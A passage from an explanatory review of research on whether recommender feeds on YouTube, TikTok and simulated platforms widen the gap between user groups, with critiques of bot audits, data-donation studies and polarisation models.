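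Hosseinmardi and colleagues also report positive baseline differences of 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the homepage, which they take as confirmation that recommendations have a moderating effect. As the regression is written, though, these figures describe a viewer who watched no centre, right or far-right videos in the first half, not an average over users. For "up next" and the homepage, a long run of centrist videos could cancel the difference. The evidence for moderation is much stronger for heavy partisan viewers than for the typical viewer.

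The recommender moved far-right viewers closer to the centre and shifted centrists little, so the gap between the two groups was smaller when bots followed recommendations than when they followed people's own choices. A separate analysis found no consistent effect on the popularity of what the bots watched, which suggests that the recommender was not simply steering them towards popular content.

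A recommender could still overreact to a short run of partisan videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested this by looking at people who had watched two to four far-right videos among the last six before the split. The longer the run, the more the person and the bot differed. People went on to watch more partisan content than the recommendations alone would have given them, which suggests the run reflected a change in their own interests.

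These findings apply to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm and said that the change had cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Nobody can now rerun the test on the older system. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and each account had a history of 60 videos, while a real account might have years of viewing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried subscribing the bots to the viewer's favourite channels for the 17 heaviest far-right histories, but it made little difference.

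### How quickly YouTube drops an old preference

In a second experiment, bots replayed either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured the "forgetting time", the number of videos it took before the recommendations matched those of a centrist with no far-right past.

| | Sidebar | Homepage |
|---|---|---|
| Average score becomes neutral | within about 30 videos | after about 30 videos |
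| Far-right videos disappear | after 30 to 40 videos | a few remain after 90 |
| Effect of 120 far-right videos instead of 30 | no clear change in speed | slower decline |

The far-right history therefore had almost no effect on the sidebar after about 30 videos, however long that history had been. A trace of it remained on the homepage. With the longer history, the homepage's average score was still falling when the experiment ended, 120 videos after the switch.

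The sidebar's suggestions may change quickly partly because they appear beside a video that is already playing. If they depend heavily on that video, they will change with it even if the system still stores the old preference. The homepage has no current video, so its suggestions are probably the better guide to what the system retains about a person.

The bots also switched completely. They watched a centrist's videos whatever their own feeds contained, so they avoided the difficulty Nadia had finding cooking videos in a feed full of sport. Recommendations could take longer to shift for someone who changes only some of their habits, or who chooses from a homepage that still offers a few of the old videos.

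### The amplification paradox

When researchers had scripted accounts click on whatever YouTube suggested, the videos became increasingly partisan or conspiratorial. But real users' browsing logs show that recommendations drive little of the viewing of such videos. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call this contradiction the amplification paradox and attribute it to differences in how scripted accounts and real users choose what to watch.

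Suppose a list of 20 videos includes three from the far right. An account that picks at random chooses one of the three 15% of the time. A person who values each far-right video a tenth as much as each of the other 17, and picks in proportion to value, chooses one 1.7% of the time (0.3 out of 17.3). As the system logs these choices, the random account gradually comes to resemble people who watch far-right videos, while the person comes to resemble people who don't. Collaborative filtering then offers the random account more far-right videos.

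Horta Ribeiro and colleagues simulated 600 users, ordered from left to right, and 600 videos on five topics. The far-left and far-right topics had 75 videos each, and these were valuable only to users near the matching end. The recommender used user-to-user collaborative filtering based on the ten most similar users, and offered 20 unseen videos at a time. All users first built up histories by choosing videos according to their tastes. The researchers then replaced one user's history with a single video and tracked that user's next choices.

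To judge whether the recommender amplified a topic, they compared consumption with what the user would choose from the whole catalogue. If $m_{ij}$ is the value of video $j$ to user $i$, the expected share of topic $q$ is

$$r_{iq} = \frac{\sum_{j \in q} m_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in C} m_{ij}}$$

where $C$ is the catalogue. A topic is amplified for a user who consumes more of it than this, and deamplified for one who consumes less.

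When users picked videos at random, both extremes became more common wherever the users had started. For a user whose first video was far right, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users picked by value, those who started in the centre rarely saw or chose either extreme. Across all starting points, users never consumed more extreme content than the baseline $r_{iq}$, and on average they consumed less.

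The simulation therefore reproduces both findings without treating politics differently from other topics. It would give the same result for any niche interest, such as Japanese carpentry, an example Horta Ribeiro and colleagues mention. But the rise under random picking was small, given that far-right videos already made up 12.5% of the catalogue. They also ran only one set of parameters, and describe the model as something like an existence proof. It shows that a simple mechanism can produce the paradox, but doesn't establish that it does so on YouTube.

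The baseline also favours the recommender because it assumes a person who can weigh up every video in the catalogue, which nobody could do without a recommender. Someone who relied on bestseller lists and friends might find far less niche content than $r_{iq}$, and the same recommender might amplify niche content relative to what that person would find. Tastes in the model are also fixed, so the feed can't create demand.

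Users with niche tastes faced the same problem of deamplification in the homogenisation studies. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that such users then turn to subscriptions and other websites, which would explain why the logs show them arriving from elsewhere.

### Donated TikTok histories

YouTube browsing logs show what people clicked on but not what they passed over. TikTok plays one video after another, so its viewing histories also show what the feed offered. EU data protection law entitles users to a copy of their data, and researchers have asked volunteers to donate theirs. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) argues that using these records avoids relying on users' unreliable memories or on the artificial behaviour of researchers' own accounts.

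Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, used donated histories to estimate how much of a feed follows from a user's earlier behaviour. They took 1,000 consecutive videos from each of 220 users and labelled a video "exploit" if it met at least one of seven conditions. For example, a video qualified if it came from the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos, or if it shared a hashtag with one that the user had liked or watched to the end. They labelled the rest "explore".

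Some matches happen by chance, so Vombatkere and colleagues also shuffled videos between users. About 20% of the shuffled videos still counted as exploit, compared with 31% for five bots that acted at random and slightly over 50% for real users. They conclude that TikTok draws on users' interests for 30% to 50% of recommendations. The lower figure comes from subtracting the 20% found by chance. This subtracts a little too much, because the chance rate applies only to videos that aren't personalised. If a fifth of those match by chance and 50% of all videos are labelled exploit, then 37.5% are personalised.

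Users with the highest exploit shares liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for users with the lowest, and got 30% of their videos from creators they followed, compared with 2%. Vombatkere and colleagues infer that liking and following affect personalisation most. But likes and follows are part of the definition of "exploit", so users who like and follow more will have higher exploit shares even if TikTok ignores both. In tests with automated accounts, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that watching had the strongest effect.

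The exploit share measures how much of the feed is related to what a user did before, not how much the feed amplifies the user's choices. For example, a user might choose sport 52% of the time and cooking otherwise, and 50 of their next 100 videos might match their earlier behaviour. If 26 of those 50 are about sport, the personalised part of the feed reproduces the user's choices. If 40 are about sport, it exaggerates them considerably. The exploit share is 50% in both cases. Even a feed made up entirely of matching videos could leave the gap between two groups unchanged.

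How well feeds respond to users' choices also varies by topic. A Washington Post analysis of histories from nearly 900 American TikTok users, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), found mental health videos "stickier" than many others. Watching one led more easily to seeing more, and they were harder to get rid of afterwards. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) tested automated accounts and found that avoiding such content for a week greatly reduced it but didn't eliminate it. These findings count against the view that feeds simply follow choices, unless people who watch mental health videos also have a more lasting interest in them.

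A newer study, *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025), used an AI model to sort 2.65 million videos from 100 donated histories into 100 clusters by their content instead of their hashtags. On a typical day, a user saw videos from about 52 clusters but spent half of their viewing time on five. About four of those five were different the next day, and a user's five most-watched clusters over six months accounted for only about a fifth of their viewing time.

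Masood and colleagues conclude that people pass through narrow "micro-bubbles" but see varied content in the long run. Some of the daily change must be chance. Users saw an average of 332 videos a day, or about six per cluster, so two or three long videos could put a cluster into the top five. The changing topics are evidence against the idea that a user's feed simply settles on one interest, but two groups could both have varied feeds and still differ consistently in their share of sport.

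They also found that the popularity of recommended videos, measured in likes, fell over time. They interpret this as growing personalisation, which would contradict the homogenisation view. But newer videos may have had less time to collect likes before the researchers looked them up.

### Choices that earlier feeds helped to produce

The studies of YouTube and TikTok start from recorded behaviour. Those who think the loop drives users apart reply that the loop has already influenced this behaviour. If it has already widened the gap in clicks, the calculated amplification factor will be too low, as in the earlier sport example, where it fell from 5 to 1.1.

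A recommender's past effects on a user's tastes can make amplification look like moderation. For example, a person might at first want far-right content 10% of the time. An older version of the recommender shows them a lot of it, their tastes drift, and they now choose it 50% of the time. If the current version offers 30%, a counterfactual bot would record a moderating effect of 20 percentage points, even though the person sees 20 points more than they originally wanted.

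In the experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, all four bots share the first 60 videos, so this problem arises only with the next 60. Those videos represent the person's own preference, but the person chose them while the platform was making recommendations, and earlier recommendations may already have changed their tastes. The experiment shows what would happen if a heavy partisan viewer now let YouTube make every choice, but not how the person became a heavy partisan viewer.

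Masood and colleagues provide a small example of exposure coming before choice. Across some 83,000 TikTok likes, the ten videos before a like resembled the liked video more than the ten after it did, although many users believe that a like immediately brings more similar videos. The average difference was 4.6 on a scale where two gaming videos were 28 apart and a gaming video and a concert video were 58 apart. A run of similar videos may have prompted the like, or TikTok may vary the feed after a like. The pattern also fits users having a lasting interest that the feed was already serving, so it doesn't show whether the exposure or the interest came first.

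Defenders of the demand view can argue that if recommendations created partisan viewers, partisan viewing should increase with months on the platform or with session length. The studies of real users that Hosseinmardi and colleagues review found no such increase on average. They also found that people who watched radical videos on YouTube consumed similar material elsewhere. When the right-wing social network Parler shut down, its users replaced it with other sources.

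The lack of a trend is weaker evidence than it seems. Stray and colleagues point out that a feedback loop eventually reaches a limit and stops causing change. A person whose habits settled years ago would show no trend whether or not the loop had shaped those habits. The link with other websites is harder to attribute to YouTube, although some of those sites have their own recommenders.

Donated histories rarely reach back to a user's early sessions. According to *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025), a TikTok export covers around six months of viewing and an Instagram export at most two weeks, while a YouTube export covers the account's whole lifetime. The "first" thousand videos in a TikTok history may therefore come from long after the user joined. A YouTube history includes the early sessions, but it doesn't show what the same person would have watched if they had received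 different recommendations.

### A comparison that starts before the loop

To separate the effect of users' own preferences from the effect of recommendations, researchers need people whose choices the platform hasn't yet influenced. They could record new users' interests before the first session, then randomly assign each user to either a personalised feed or one that ignores their behaviour. After some months, everyone would choose from the same evenly mixed selection of content.

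Suppose sport fans and cooking fans who get the neutral feed differ by 4 percentage points in how often they choose sport, and those who get the personalised feed differ by 7. Suppose also that the personalised feeds differ by 12 points in their share of sport. The choice gap in the neutral group is the baseline, so the amplification factor is 12 divided by 4, or 3. The extra 3 points in the personalised group's choice gap are preference drift caused by personalisation. If the choice gap were 4 points in both groups and the personalised feeds also differed by 4, the demand view would be right.

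Existing users can't start again, but researchers can add a random change to their history. Stray and colleagues propose a browser extension that would engage with selected videos in the background to see how recommendations change. A separate experiment would add videos to people's feeds and survey their views.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, apply the same principle to automated TikTok accounts. They copy an account's history into several clones and then change how some of the clones behave. Because the clones share that history, it can't explain later differences between their feeds. Experiments with clones can measure how exposure responds to a change in behaviour, but clones have no tastes that could drift, so only experiments with people can measure that part of the loop.

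## What simulations must assume before groups drift apart

In a simulation, researchers set each group's preferences themselves, so they know what each group would choose without a recommender. They can then change one condition at a time and see whether a small difference between groups grows. Most of the simulations described so far followed single users or averaged over all pairs of users. Fewer simulations compare groups directly, and the gap widens in those only under particular conditions.

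### Bias disparity

Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas (2018), in *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems*, proposed a measure of how far a group's recommendations depart from its own choices. For a group $G$ and a category of items $C$,

$$BD(G,C) = \frac{\text{share of } C \text{ in recommendations} - \text{share of } C \text{ in choices}}{\text{share of } C \text{ in choices}}$$

Their definition first divides both shares by the category's share of the catalogue, but that factor cancels out.

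In the earlier example, group A chose sport 52% of the time and group B 48%, and the platform filled 60% of A's feed and 40% of B's with sport. Bias disparity is 8/52, or 0.15, for A and −8/48, or −0.17, for B. Both figures look small, but the gap between the groups has grown from 4 points to 20. If the platform had raised sport's share by a fifth for both groups, to 62.4% and 57.6%, each would have a bias disparity of 0.20, but the gap would be only 4.8 points.

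A large bias disparity doesn't mean that groups are separating. The gap between groups widens only if a category gains more percentage points in the feed of the group that already chose it more.

### Groups that are too alike to separate

Tsintzou and colleagues simulated 1,000 users in two equal groups and 1,000 items in two equal categories. Each group preferred a different category. Users chose about 50 items each, and user-to-user collaborative filtering then recommended ten more.

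When each group chose its favourite category up to 60% of the time, that category's share of the recommendations stayed the same or fell. Above 60% the share rose sharply, and at 80% each group received recommendations only from its favourite category. The groups therefore had to differ by more than 20 percentage points before the recommender increased the difference between them.

Counting shared items helps explain this threshold. Suppose the groups' preferences are 52% and 48%, and users choose at random within each category. Two users then share 2.504 items on average if they are from the same group and 2.496 if they are from different groups. Chance variation in the overlap is far larger than that difference, so a user's closest neighbours come almost equally from both groups. With preferences of 80% and 20%, the averages are 3.4 and 1.6, and the neighbours come mostly from the user's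 own group.

The threshold stayed in about the same place when Tsintzou and colleagues ran a feedback loop for five rounds. In each round, users accepted about seven of the ten recommendations, and the system added the accepted ones to its data. Differences shrank if they started below the threshold and grew if they started above it.

Group size also mattered. With both groups at 70%, a group that made up 30% or less of users received less of its favourite category than it had chosen, because the larger group's behaviour dominated. Groups that made up between 35% and 50% of users became more distinct. However, a small group could influence a larger one that had no preference of its own. Even when the group with a preference made up only 5% of users, the other 95% received more of that group's favourite category than they had chosen.

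The size of the category had a similar effect. If a category filled 60% to 70% of the catalogue, a group that chose it 70% of the time was choosing it little or no more often than its share of the catalogue. The recommender then drew that group towards the other category, probably because the other group's choices fell on fewer items and each of those items collected more votes.

### Tests on film and book histories

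Tsintzou and colleagues also used real ratings of Action and Romance films from 981 men and 278 women on MovieLens. Converted into shares, their results show that Action made up 71% of men's choices and 86% of their recommendations, compared with 49% and 57% for women. Action's share rose for both groups, but the gap between them grew from about 22 points to 29. Women's Action share still rose, to 54%, when the data included equal numbers of men and women, so the male majority was not the only cause.

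In *Crank up the volume* (2019), Lin, Mobasher and colleagues tested eight algorithms on nearly the same data. User-to-user and item-to-item filtering again gave both groups more Action. Item-to-item filtering changed women's recommendations more than men's, which probably narrowed the gap between them. BiasedMF and SVD++, two versions of matrix factorisation trained to predict star ratings, also narrowed the gap by moving both groups' Action share towards 50%. A third version, the implicit-feedback method of Hu and colleagues, widened the gap by slightly raising men's share and slightly lowering women's.

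The two methods that narrowed the gap between the groups, BiasedMF and SVD++, were also the least accurate. On a ranking score where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.20 and 0.17, while listing the most popular films scored 0.48. Both methods may have narrowed the gap because they failed to learn what people liked.

In a second test by Lin and colleagues, science fiction initially made up 70% of men's choices and 67% of women's, with crime films making up the rest. The neighbour-based methods raised science fiction's share by similar proportions for both groups, amplifying their shared preference with no sign of the groups splitting.

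The ranking of algorithms doesn't carry over to other data. In *Bias Disparity in Collaborative Recommendation*, Mansoury, Burke and colleagues (2019) compared men and women among 1,355 heavy users of the review site Yelp, inferring gender from first names. The neighbour-based methods distorted preferences less than matrix factorisation did, which the researchers attribute to the unusually large number of ratings per user. They also measured how much more one group's recommendations changed than the other's, which is close to measuring the change in the gap. But they took the absolute value, so a gap that widened gets the same score as one that narrowed by the same amount.

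Ekstrand and Kluver (2021), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, came closest to measuring the per-round multiplier in the two-group model. They compared the share of books by women in people's reading histories with the share in their recommendations, and fitted the line

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{share recommended}) = b + s\,\operatorname{logit}(\text{share read})$$

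where $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. If $b$ is zero, this is the sharpening curve from the two-group model with $s$ in place of $\beta$. A slope of 1 passes a reader's leaning on unchanged. With a slope of 0.5, readers at 60% and 40% would get recommendations at about 55% and 45%, and with a slope of 1.5, at about 65% and 35%. Because the data come from working recommenders, the slope reflects both ranking and the mixing of different readers' data.

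Most slopes were above 0.5 when the recommenders learned from which books people had interacted with, and much smaller when they learned from star ratings. Ekstrand and Kluver say that recommendations varied less between readers than reading histories did. In their figures for the book site Goodreads, however, Bayesian personalised ranking had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points for recommendations, compared with 27 for histories. The extra spread may not reflect readers' own leanings, because the model also includes variation unrelated to what they had read. By contrast, one factorisation model trained on ratings from the site BookCrossing recommended only 69 different books in 50,000 recommendations, which left almost no room for readers' lists to differ.

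All the tests on real histories measure a single set of recommendations, so they show whether a recommender would start to widen a gap, but not what happens after people respond to those recommendations.

### Two groups on either side of a switch

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give an example in which two similar groups separate completely. Each user has an opinion $x$ between 0, strong disinterest in a topic, and 1, strong interest. Group 1 starts between 0.5 and 0.7 and group 2 between 0.3 and 0.5. After each recommendation $r$, the opinion becomes

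$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\, r_t, \qquad r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_t > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is how strongly a recommendation influences the user. The groups' averages start at 0.6 and 0.4. Everyone in group 1 moves towards 1 and everyone in group 2 towards 0, so after $t$ steps the gap between the averages is $1 - 0.8(1-\alpha)^t$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it grows from 0.20 to 0.28 after one step, 0.72 after ten and 0.97 after thirty.

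The groups separate because the recommendation, $r_t$, jumps from 0 to 1 when a user's opinion passes 0.5, which lies exactly between the two groups. The rest of the update only averages the user's opinion with the recommendation. If $r_t$ equaled the user's current opinion, nobody would move. If the switch were at 0.8, everyone would see content at 0 and the groups would converge. Two members of group 1 who start at 0.51 and 0.69 are almost as far apart as the two group averages, but they become more alike because both see content at 1.

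The difference in exposure also doesn't grow. The ranking rule shows group 1 only content at 1 and group 2 only content at 0 from the first recommendation onwards, and the loop then moves their opinions to match.

Real groups usually overlap. Suppose one group's opinions are spread evenly between 0.42 and 0.62 and the other's between 0.38 and 0.58, so the averages are 0.52 and 0.48. Then 60% of the first group and 40% of the second are above 0.5, so the switch turns a 4-point gap in average opinion into a 20-point gap in exposure. The opinion gap eventually grows fivefold to match, but both groups end up with many members at each extreme.

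De Pasquale and colleagues then replace a share $\varepsilon$ of recommendations with content drawn at random from the whole range. On average, the recommendations now pull a user who is above 0.5 towards $1-\varepsilon/2$ instead of 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the groups settle near 0.9 and 0.1, except for any users whom random content moves across 0.5. The gap of about 0.8 is smaller than without random content but still four times the original.

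In their simulation, more random content reduced both polarisation and engagement, which they assume is proportional to $x \cdot r$. On a scale from 0 to 1, though, this formula doesn't justify the switching rule. A user at 0.4 would have an engagement of 0.4 with content at 1 and 0 with content at 0, so a system that maximised engagement would show content at 1 to both groups and bring them together. The formula gives matching content higher engagement in both groups only if opinions run from −1 to 1.

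Personalisation can also polarise people in other models, but the models differ on the remedy. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, model a recommender that learns while its users' preferences drift towards its recommendations. They find that relying more on known preferences and exploring less can polarise users. In a simulation described in *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks*, personalisation had a small polarising effect even on users who updated their beliefs rationally, and giving those users a taste for novelty did not significantly reduce it.

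A difference between groups can also change who remains on a platform. In a second example from De Pasquale and colleagues, group 1 starts with 495 of 1,000 users. Its members each have a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation, compared with 50% for members of group 2. Users who receive nothing leave, and newcomers join each group in proportion to its current size. On average, group 1 would fall to about 26% of users after ten rounds. In the simulation by Tsintzou and colleagues, a group that small moved closer to the majority. Unequal chances of receiving a recommendation could therefore shrink a group, then make its remaining members' feeds more like everyone else's.

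### Opinions tied to inner beliefs

The switching example lets recommendations move opinions without limit. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, add a pull towards each person's fixed inner belief $x^{\circ}$. For one topic and a user with no social contacts, their model reduces to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,(x^{\circ} - x) + (u - x)$$

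where $u$ is the recommendation and $a$ is the strength of the inner belief. Suppose opinions run in both directions from a neutral zero and the recommender shows content $k$ times as strong as the user's current opinion. The gap in opinion between two groups then settles at $a/(a+1-k)$ times the gap in their inner beliefs, as long as $k$ is below $1+a$.

With $a = 1$, a recommender that mirrors current opinions leaves the gap unchanged. One that exaggerates opinions by half doubles the gap, and one that doubles opinions lets the gap grow without limit. This is the earlier formula for constant tastes in another form, where $k$ is the steepness $\beta$, $1/(1+a)$ is the share of clicks that follow the feed, and the groups don't mix.

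Mariano and Frasca let the platform choose its recommendations instead of fixing $k$ in advance. The platform balances a reward for engagement against penalties for polarisation, for straying from what users would think without recommendations, and for recommending too forcefully. Mariano and Frasca derive a condition on the weights that keeps this problem well behaved. If the penalty for mismatched recommendations is small and the penalty for forceful ones stays fixed, doubling the weight on engagement roughly quadruples the combined weight needed on the penalties for polarisation and straying. When the condition fails, some versions of the model become unstable despite the inner beliefs.

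### A mixed group in political news

The models above place people on a single scale. In *The Interaction between Political Typology and Filter Bubbles in News Recommendation*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2021) simulated people whose views vary by topic. They used nine political types from Pew Research Center surveys, with 100 simulated users of each type. The users read real articles, which the researchers had labelled with one or more of 14 topics and one of five positions from left to right. Each user received 1,000 recommendations, and preferences stayed fixed throughout.

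Pew's "devout and diverse" type leans right on most topics but left on race, welfare and health care. One simulated user of this type valued strongly left-leaning articles about racism at 0.82 and moderately right-leaning ones at 0.10. Collaborative filtering still grouped these users with consistently right-leaning types and gave them more right-leaning articles on race and welfare than they wanted. Liu and colleagues found this by comparing the recommendations with those of an "oracle" that knew everyone's preferences and achieved the same click rate.

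This kind of absorption made the mixed group's feed on race more like that of conservatives and less like that of Democrats with similar views on race. The mixed group was at least as large as any other type, but the right-leaning types together outnumbered it. A study that compared only left and right could miss this change.

The algorithm also changed the direction of the effect. On average, a recommender based on the words in articles gave "country first conservatives" 113 more immigration articles that leaned strongly right than the oracle did. Collaborative filtering gave them fewer than the oracle did, because it grouped them with more typical conservatives, whose views on immigration were less extreme. These differences arose even though users' preferences never changed.

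### Creators who follow their audience

If creators change what they make in response to their viewers, the catalogue itself can divide. In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, the system shows each user one creator at a time and is more likely to choose a closer match. Users move towards creators they like and away from those they dislike, and creators adjust to their audiences in the same way.

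The study proves that users and creators eventually form at most two clusters, at opposite poles, if every creator always has some minimum chance of reaching every user and neither side changes too quickly. Random recommendations guarantee that minimum chance, so they cannot prevent this clustering. They can even speed it up, because creators who reach the same audience adapt in the same direction.

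Steeper ranking gives creators more distinct audiences and slows the formation of clusters. But once two equal clusters exist, it makes their feeds more different. At a steepness of 1, users still get about 12% of their recommendations from the opposite pole, so the exposure gap is 76 percentage points. At a steepness of 3, they get less than 1%, and the gap is over 99 points.

Restricting each user to the $k$ best-matching creators breaks the condition in the proof and allows more clusters to survive. The study simulated 50 creators and measured how closely they lined up along a single direction, with 1 meaning completely. The score was 1.00 without a restriction, 0.50 when users saw their ten best matches, and 0.27 when they saw only the best one, which is about what random starting positions would give. Creators stayed varied because the restriction gave each user a very narrow range of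 content.

The proof doesn't establish that two particular groups of users will end up at opposite poles. Both could end up at the same pole, or each could split evenly between the two. The proof also doesn't estimate how long the process takes. Polarisation was weaker in simulations where some user characteristics stayed fixed.

### Agents played by language models

All these models depend on a formula for how people respond to content. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) replaces that formula with language models. Each of the 100 agents had a level of stubbornness and an opinion about remote work, scored from −1 to 1. Agents wrote posts, and those who received one reported their new opinion. The recommender either added new connections to the network or showed posts to agents who weren't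 connected to the writer. It chose these agents by the number of contacts they shared with the writer, or by a mix of closeness in the network and similarity of opinion.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues measured polarisation as the variance of opinions. After 200 steps, it was 0.64 without recommendations and 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them. Part of the increase occurred because agents with recommendations saw more posts. When the researchers compared runs after the same number of exposures, the increase was 0.04 to 0.08.

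Variance also can't show whether groups have separated. If half of all agents are at 0.8 and half are at −0.8, the variance is 0.64 regardless of who belongs to which group. With two equal groups, the gap between their averages is 1.6 if each group holds a single opinion, but zero if each is split evenly. The agents' starting opinions were clustered by community, so the simulation results could have included the gap between communities, but they include only totals for the whole network.

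The agents' reactions may also have caused much of the polarisation. After a post from the opposite side, they moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model. After a more moderate post from their own side, they became more extreme in about a fifth of cases. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues measured these tendencies instead of choosing them, but they did so in language models, and they say how well such simulations reflect human behaviour is still an open question.

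### What each assumption does to the gap

The table brings these results together with those of the earlier models. The last column covers the assumption as the simulations use it.

| Assumption | Effect on the between-group gap | Measured or chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper ranking | Widens it if each group's feed depends mainly on its own behaviour. With adapting creators, delays the split but makes feeds differ more after it | Partly measured, for single sets of book recommendations |
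| Preference drift | Widens it if the groups already see different content. Narrows it if they see the same content and move towards it | Chosen |
| Fixed inner tastes | Keep it within a limit, unless recommendations exaggerate current behaviour too strongly | Chosen |
| More exploration | Usually narrows it or slows its growth. With adapting creators, can speed up a split | Chosen |
| Higher adoption rate | Increases whichever effect the recommender already has | Chosen |
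| Smaller catalogue in use | Narrows it if everyone gets the same few items | Measured on real datasets |
| Group membership correlates with behaviour | Necessary for a systematic gap. A stronger correlation makes widening more likely | Measured for some groups and categories |

The entry for adoption follows from the formula for constant tastes. As adoption rises and more clicks follow the feed, the difference between groups grows if the per-round multiplier is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. This is one reason Barlacchi and colleagues could find large rises in overlap at full adoption without contradicting models in which adoption drives groups apart.

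The best-measured assumption is that groups behave differently, but the size of the difference varies widely, even within one dataset. Men and women on MovieLens differed by 22 points on Action and by 3 points on science fiction. A gap as small as 3 points can grow when people also differ in what else they watch. The simulated users of Tsintzou and colleagues did not differ in this way, so the 20-point threshold may be too high for real groups. Researchers could test this by setting the gap in one category of real users' histories to 4 points and leaving everything else unchanged.

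Evidence on ranking is more limited. Ekstrand and Kluver calculated their slopes using real reading histories but researchers' own recommenders, and a commercial feed's slope could be steeper or flatter. The control-theory example uses a switch, the steepest rule possible, which its designers chose to illustrate a mechanism.

The assumptions about how people respond to recommendations have the least support. Users in the control-theory example take in every recommendation, and the language-model agents read every post they receive. In the simulation by Tsintzou and colleagues, users accept about 70% of recommendations only because the acceptance rule produces that figure. Industry estimates, such as the one for Netflix, count what people watched after a suggestion, including films they would have found anyway.

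In the formula for constant tastes, a modest change in the share of clicks that follow the feed can determine whether a gap levels off or keeps growing, but none of the group simulations estimated that share from real behaviour.

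## Whether test accounts on real platforms are shown different content

To audit a real recommender instead of a simulated one, researchers open new accounts, script what each one watches and skips, and record what the platform recommends. The users are still artificial, but the ranking system, the catalogue and the other people whose behaviour trains the system are real. Because the test accounts' behaviour is entirely scripted, differences between their feeds can't come from users' prior interests.

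### How an audit separates a response from noise

The simplest design runs two accounts at the same time, with the same country, language and schedule. One is a control, and the other differs in a single behaviour. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, each account scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. In one pair, both accounts watched ordinary videos to the end, but one played videos with hashtags such as "cooking" or "gaming" for four times their length. In another pair, one account liked videos with such hashtags and the control did not.

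Accounts that behave identically still get different feeds. In one audit, two accounts that followed the same script had an average Jaccard overlap of only 10% between their videos' hashtags. A similar audit more than three years earlier had found 35%. An overlap of 10% between one "boy" account and one "girl" account would therefore be no evidence that gender affected their feeds.

Changes over time need a control as well. The same audit compared the play counts of the first and last 125 videos that each account saw. Popularity fell by 70% for accounts that lingered on chosen topics and by 64% for their controls, which watched every video in the same way, so a fall in popularity does not by itself show growing personalisation. This is a reason to be cautious about Masood and colleagues' study of donated TikTok histories, which interpreted a similar fall as personalisation.

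The choice of measure can also change the result. By the Jaccard measure, feeds in different countries overlapped about a tenth as much as the feeds of American control accounts did with one another. A looser measure, which counted two videos as similar if they shared a hashtag or part of one, gave a similarity of about 65% across most countries and 80% to 90% among the American controls.

Some scripted behaviour may never reach the recommender. When the researchers requested their accounts' data from TikTok, the viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts that used only the website were also missing most of theirs. The audit's finding that watching had the strongest effect may therefore partly reflect the loss of likes and follows. TikTok also banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, mostly accounts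 that had only watched videos.

One pair of accounts isn't enough, even if perfectly matched, because chance can separate identical accounts, as with Tom and Nadia. Running the pair for longer doesn't help, since each account still follows only one of many possible paths. Few audits run many accounts per script.

### How quickly TikTok follows an interest

Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, ran 42 accounts in the summer of 2024. Each account was assigned an interest in gaming, food or both. A language model used each video's description and hashtags to classify whether it matched the account's interest. If it did, the account liked the video, replayed it one to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise, the account skipped to the next video after playing 5% to 10% of it. Most accounts watched about 3,000 videos over a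 week.

Recommendations of videos matching an account's interests began to rise sharply after an average of 66 videos for gaming accounts, 140 for food accounts and 93 for accounts with both interests. Over the whole run, matching videos made up 67% of the feed for gaming accounts and accounts with both interests, and 52% for food accounts. Baumann and colleagues estimate that browsing 200 videos takes about an hour and a half, so for most accounts the rise began within a single evening's use.

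The feed then settled into a mixture of topics. The next video was about gaming 68.4% of the time after a gaming video and 67% of the time after any other video. For food, the figures were 56% and 50%. The topic of one video therefore made little difference to the topic of the next, at least for accounts with long and one-sided histories. The example with Nadia, by contrast, had an uninterrupted run of sport.

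Accounts that treated gaming and food videos alike received feeds that were about 49% gaming and 18% food. Baumann and colleagues suggest that this may be because gaming videos are more plentiful, easier to classify or more engaging for other users.

Baumann and colleagues call a rise in matching videos over a baseline "amplification". One baseline was the share of matching videos before the turning point, and another was their share in the feeds of accounts with the other interest. The researchers could not use accounts without interests as a baseline, because TikTok removed those accounts during the experiment.

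The exposure gap in this audit was smaller than the behavioural gap behind it. The gaming accounts gave all their likes and replays to gaming, and the food accounts gave all theirs to food, so the behavioural gap was 100 percentage points. The gap in gaming's share of the feed was at most 67 points, which makes the amplification factor less than 1. No experiment with scripts this extreme could find a factor above 1, because an exposure gap can't be larger than 100 points. The audit provides good evidence that TikTok responds quickly to a strong and consistent signal, but it doesn't show how TikTok responds to a weak one.

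### Politics stays and climate change disappears

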